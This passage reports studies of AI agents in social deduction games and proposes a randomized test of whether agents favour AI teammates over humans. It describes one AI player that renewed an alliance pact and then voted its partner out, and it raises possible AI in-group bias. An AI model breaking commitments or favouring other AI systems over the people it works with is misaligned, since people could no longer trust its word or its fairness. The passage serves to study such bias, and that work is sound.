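Players formed alliances without any rule telling them to. In one game that Murphy prints, a player voted against an opponent for belonging to a group that was targeting its "primary ally". Another player agreed in the first round not to vote against a partner and later renewed the pact, but voted that partner out in the last round before the final. It told the jury that this made it "rule-first, not loyalty-first", and lost the final. The published excerpt doesn't identify the models, so we can't tell whether either alliance was between models from the same company. Murphy also warns that the stakes were low, since the models received no explicit reward for winning.

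### Human and AI allies

All the players in *Agent Island* were models, so the game can't show whether models would favour another AI over a person. The games between people and agents described earlier don't show this either, because the researchers were measuring other things.

Rahimirad and colleagues' Avalon games illustrate the difficulty. In most of them, three AI agents and one person played the good side against two people. An agent that trusted every AI and distrusted every human would have been right about four of the other five players and wrong only about its human teammate, so its bias could have passed for good judgment. Zelai Xu and colleagues found that a person playing with six of their agents won almost as often as another copy of the agent did in the same seat. This makes a large bias toward AI partners less likely in those agents, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed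 in a team's win rate.

A proper test would assign people and AI agents to both teams at random, then compare how often an agent trusts, protects or accuses a human and an AI with the same role and similar behaviour. It would also need to tell the agent correctly which players were human in some games, tell it nothing in others, and give it false labels in the rest. If the agent trusted players more whenever they were labelled "AI", the label would be the cause. If labels made no difference but the agent still preferred AI players, the likely cause would be the way they write or play. Detecting a preference of about 8 percentage points would take roughly 600 votes on each kind of partner, and more in practice because votes within the same game influence one another.
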